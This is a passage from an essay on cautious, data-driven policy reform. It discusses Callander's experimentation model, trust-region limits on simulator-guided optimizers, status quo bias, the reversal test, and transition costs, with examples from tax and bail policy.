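Once the new policy is in force, everyone sees its actual outcome and the calculation starts again from there. If the gap has fallen to 4, the next move is 2. If the policy has overshot the ideal, the search continues between the two policies already tried, where outcomes are less uncertain. Halfway between tried policies 3 units apart, the variance is 3, compared with 6 at the same distance beyond the tried range.

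Early steps in this model are often large and later ones small, which goes against Lindblom's advice to proceed by small steps throughout. Callander mentions the Federal Reserve's switch to money-supply targets from 1979 to 1982. The results were mixed, but the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that people learned so much from the experiment because it was so radical.

The search can also get stuck. If the first move of 3 goes so badly that the gap widens from 5 to more than 7.25, people return to the old policy and stop searching, even though they know that a better policy exists. Trying again from the new position has a higher expected loss than keeping the gap of 5. In Callander's simulations, which use the same slope and variance, between 17% and 50% of searches ended this way, depending on the starting gap. On average, societies that started 10 units from the ideal ended up with better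 outcomes than those that started 5 away, partly because people closer to the ideal were more likely to return to the old policy and stay there.

Voters in this model care only about the current period, so they put no value on what their successors would learn from a trial. Callander and Hummel (2014), in *Preemptive Policy Experimentation*, show that expecting to lose power can lead an official to experiment, because the result will influence the next government's choices.

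Listokin (2008) argues in *Learning Through Policy Variation* that uncertainty about outcomes is an advantage when a government can reverse a policy. Suppose one reform is certain to gain 1 unit a year, while another will either gain 10 every year or lose 10 every year, with equal probability. If the government can cancel a failure after one year at no cost, then over ten years the certain reform gains 10 and the risky one gains 45 on average.

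This arithmetic supports bolder trials, but only under conditions that many public rules don't meet. Cancelling a bail rule doesn't undo the crimes or detentions it caused. A government may also fail to cancel a bad policy. National Affairs' *Can Government Replicate Success?* observes that political inertia can keep large, ineffective programmes in place. The example also assumes even odds, which may be too generous to a reform that an optimizer has picked.

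### Resetting the anchor with real data

A government doesn't have to settle for the gain from one cautious step. It can move the anchor in four stages:

1. Adopt the best policy within the current limit.
2. Leave it in force until people have had time to respond, and record what they do.
3. Compare the results with the forecast, and refit the simulator to the old and new data together.
4. Measure the next limit from the new policy.

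In the earlier illustration, suppose the modellers use data from each new policy to measure the real slope at that policy, and keep the same bound on how fast errors grow beyond it. The cautious step is then always a quarter of the measured slope. The table compares this approach with that of a designer who resets the anchor after every simulated step and never collects new data.

| | Simulator right | Overstates by $d^2/2$ | Overstates by $3d^2/2$ |
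|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible real gain | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| One cautious step | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Four steps, with real data before each reset | 7.2 | 4.0 | 2 |
| Four steps, reset in the simulator only | 7.2 | 3.5 | −4.0 |
| Many steps, reset in the simulator only | 8 | 0 | −16 |

With real data, four steps recover 90% of the possible gain if the simulator was right. If it was as wrong as the modellers feared, the measured slope after the first step is zero and the government stops. Without real data, the search ends at a distance of 4, where an optimizer with no limit would also have ended. Each small step looks safe because the designer assumes the simulator has no error at each new anchor, although nobody has checked it there.

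In Callander's model, too, uncertainty grows with the distance from the nearest policy whose outcome people have *observed*. So two moves of 3 with no observation in between carry a variance of 24, the same as a single move of 6.

Data from the new policy justify a reset only if they show how people respond to that policy. A tax cut that everyone expects to be temporary mainly shows how people shift income between years, as Lucas argued about investment credits. A recession in the same year could hide the effect of the reform, so it helps if some regions keep the old rule for comparison. A single good result may also be luck. National Affairs attributes much of the difficulty of scaling up successful programmes to a lack of scepticism and of patience to wait for replicated results.

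The comparison in stage 3 should also help set the next limit. In the illustration, the simulator forecasts a gain of 3.5 from the first step. If the real gain is 3.4, the modellers have some reason to allow a longer step next time. If it is 2, they should allow a shorter one or stop. Programs for numerical optimization commonly adjust their trust regions this way, but they can check the real function in a fraction of a second. A tax reform may take years to show its effects, and the gains forgone by limiting the step are lost in the meantime.

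### When a fixed anchor goes stale

An anchor can become less useful even if nobody moves it. Suppose a tax rate of 37% applies to incomes above 100,000, and prices and wages then double. The law is the same, but the rate now applies to people with half the real income, and the old data contain little information about how they respond. Similarly, if remote work makes it easier to move abroad, a simulator fitted to earlier years will mispredict emigration under both the existing policy and any replacement.

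Callander's model leaves this out because the path from policies to outcomes never changes. In reality, a shock could shift an existing policy's outcome from 1 unit away from the ideal to 5 units away. If the slope stayed the same, the best response would change from staying put to moving 3.

The government can fix a stale anchor by collecting recent data under the existing rule and refitting the simulator, which may not require any reform. If the new data show that the old text now has quite different effects, the government also has to choose whether to stay close to the rule's text or to its original effects. Raising the threshold to 200,000 changes the text but keeps the tax on the same kind of people. In a sudden emergency there may be no recent data from any rule, in which case staying close to ordinary policy gives little protection.

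### Is the preference for the existing policy a bias?

People tend to favour whatever they already have, which casts some doubt on a safeguard that favours the existing policy. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave hypothetical decisions to 486 students. In one, the student was a water commissioner dividing a limited supply between a town and farmers during a drought. All the students received the same information about demand, but the previous commissioner's allocation to the town differed:

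| Previous allocation to the town (acre-feet) | Average allocation the students chose |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 200,000 |

The previous figure influenced the students, but they did not simply copy it. Some may have assumed that the earlier commissioner had good reasons for it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser allow for this inference in two of their other questions.

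They found a similar pattern in real choices. Harvard employees could change their health plan every year, but in most years fewer than 4% did. In every age group, long-standing employees were about two to four times as likely as new ones to have the traditional Blue Cross plan. If both groups wanted roughly the same things, many of the long-standing employees were probably keeping a plan they would no longer have chosen.

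The officials who limit how far a policy designer can move from the existing tax schedule may be attached to that schedule, even though the designer is not. They could choose a width of 0.5 because change makes them uneasy, then justify it by citing the simulator's errors.

### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect this kind of bias. When people think that increasing some quantity would be bad, they should consider whether decreasing it would also be bad. If they think it would, they should explain why the current value is better than those on either side. Few values of a continuous quantity are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were.

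Someone who opposes raising a 37% tax rate should therefore say whether 36% would be better. If they think neither change would be an improvement, they need a reason. Bostrom and Ord consider evolution as a possible reason to keep human traits as they are, but reply that circumstances have changed and evolution never aimed at human welfare. A similar reply applies to laws, because circumstances change and the bargaining that produces a law may not serve everyone's welfare.

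A trust region doesn't fail the test, because using one doesn't imply that 37% is the best rate. It allows moves in both directions and limits only their size. Bostrom and Ord note that the test is less decisive for very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain a local optimum. So the test is strongest against a government that refuses even small changes, and much weaker against one that takes small steps but refuses to jump to 85%.

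Bostrom and Ord would still object that an unfamiliar policy may turn out much better than expected, so uncertainty supports the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. This objection is fair when an official is assessing a single proposal, but it is weaker when a search selected the proposal because it scored best. If ten reforms have no real effect and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking reform will show a gain of about 1.5 on average. This justifies some extra suspicion of whatever the search recommends.

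In Callander's model, with a gap of 1.5, any move in either direction increases the expected loss, even though a better policy exists. Keeping the existing policy is reasonable for people who dislike risk and care only about the present.

### Transition costs and reliance

Even a clearly better policy may not be worth the cost of switching. Bostrom and Ord use the example of the United States and the metric system, whose advantages few people doubt. They add that people easily exaggerate such costs, because a transition happens once and the benefits continue. A reform that costs $30 million to introduce and gains $2 million a year would pay for itself after 15 years.

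Much of the harm from changing a rule comes from disrupting plans that people made under it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser list long-term contracts, training for a particular employer and computer systems that are expensive to replace. They consider it perfectly rational to stay put for such reasons, but these reasons can't explain why people stayed put in their experiments, where switching cost nothing. People who bought a house or saved for retirement under the existing tax law may have a reasonable complaint if it suddenly changes, as Feldstein's bondholders would.

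These costs belong in the score the designer maximizes, because a divergence penalty chosen to guard against simulator errors may be far too large or too small to account for the costs as well. They can also favour fewer, larger steps. In the middle column of the table on resetting, successive steps gain 3, 0.75 and 0.19. If each change costs 0.5 to introduce, the third step isn't worth taking.

Bostrom and Ord designed the *double reversal test* to account for transition costs. Suppose people think that neither 90 nor 110 would be better than the current weekly benefit of 100. Food prices then rise, and the government increases the benefit to 110 so that recipients can buy as much as before. Later, prices fall back. If people now oppose cutting the benefit to 100, they seem to think that 110 is better at the original prices, which makes it hard to see why they opposed 110 at the start.

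The test is less convincing for benefits than for Bostrom and Ord's main example, a treatment that raises intelligence. By the time prices fall, recipients may have taken on higher rents, so a cut would hurt more than never having had the increase. Bostrom and Ord think that people getting used to a change is unlikely to matter much in their case, but it could easily decide the answer for taxes and benefits.

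### Who pays for caution

A tight limit often harms different people from the ones it protects. Suppose a county makes 5,000 bail decisions a year and needlessly detains 400 people. A limit lets the designer change 2% of decisions, or 100 a year, and the county resets the anchor annually. Even if every change correctly releases someone, 300 people are still needlessly detained in the first year, 200 in the second and 100 in the third. The forgone gain is avoiding those 600 detentions, and the detained people bear nearly all of the loss. The limit mainly protects other people, who might become victims if the simulator wrongly recommends releasing someone dangerous.

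The methods of Petrik and colleagues and of Ben-Michael and colleagues do not count this harm as a loss, because they score every new rule against the existing one. That is a reasonable way to test whether a change is safe, but it doesn't show that waiting is harmless.

Callander finds that a worse starting point justifies a larger move, but in his basic model the starting point is measured by its distance from the median voter's ideal. If the outcome is 1 unit from that ideal, policy stays where it is. A minority whose ideal lies 5 units from the outcome would want to move 3 units, but has no way to do so in the model.

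People's reliance on an existing policy isn't a decisive reason to keep it, because those with the most to lose from reform may be those whom an unjust rule has favoured. A government can compensate them or give them notice without making everyone else wait for the full change. Some objections to a rule also don't depend on a simulator. If a bail rule treats two groups differently for no good reason, a legislature can remove the difference because it is unfair, then collect data under the corrected rule and use that rule as the designer's anchor.
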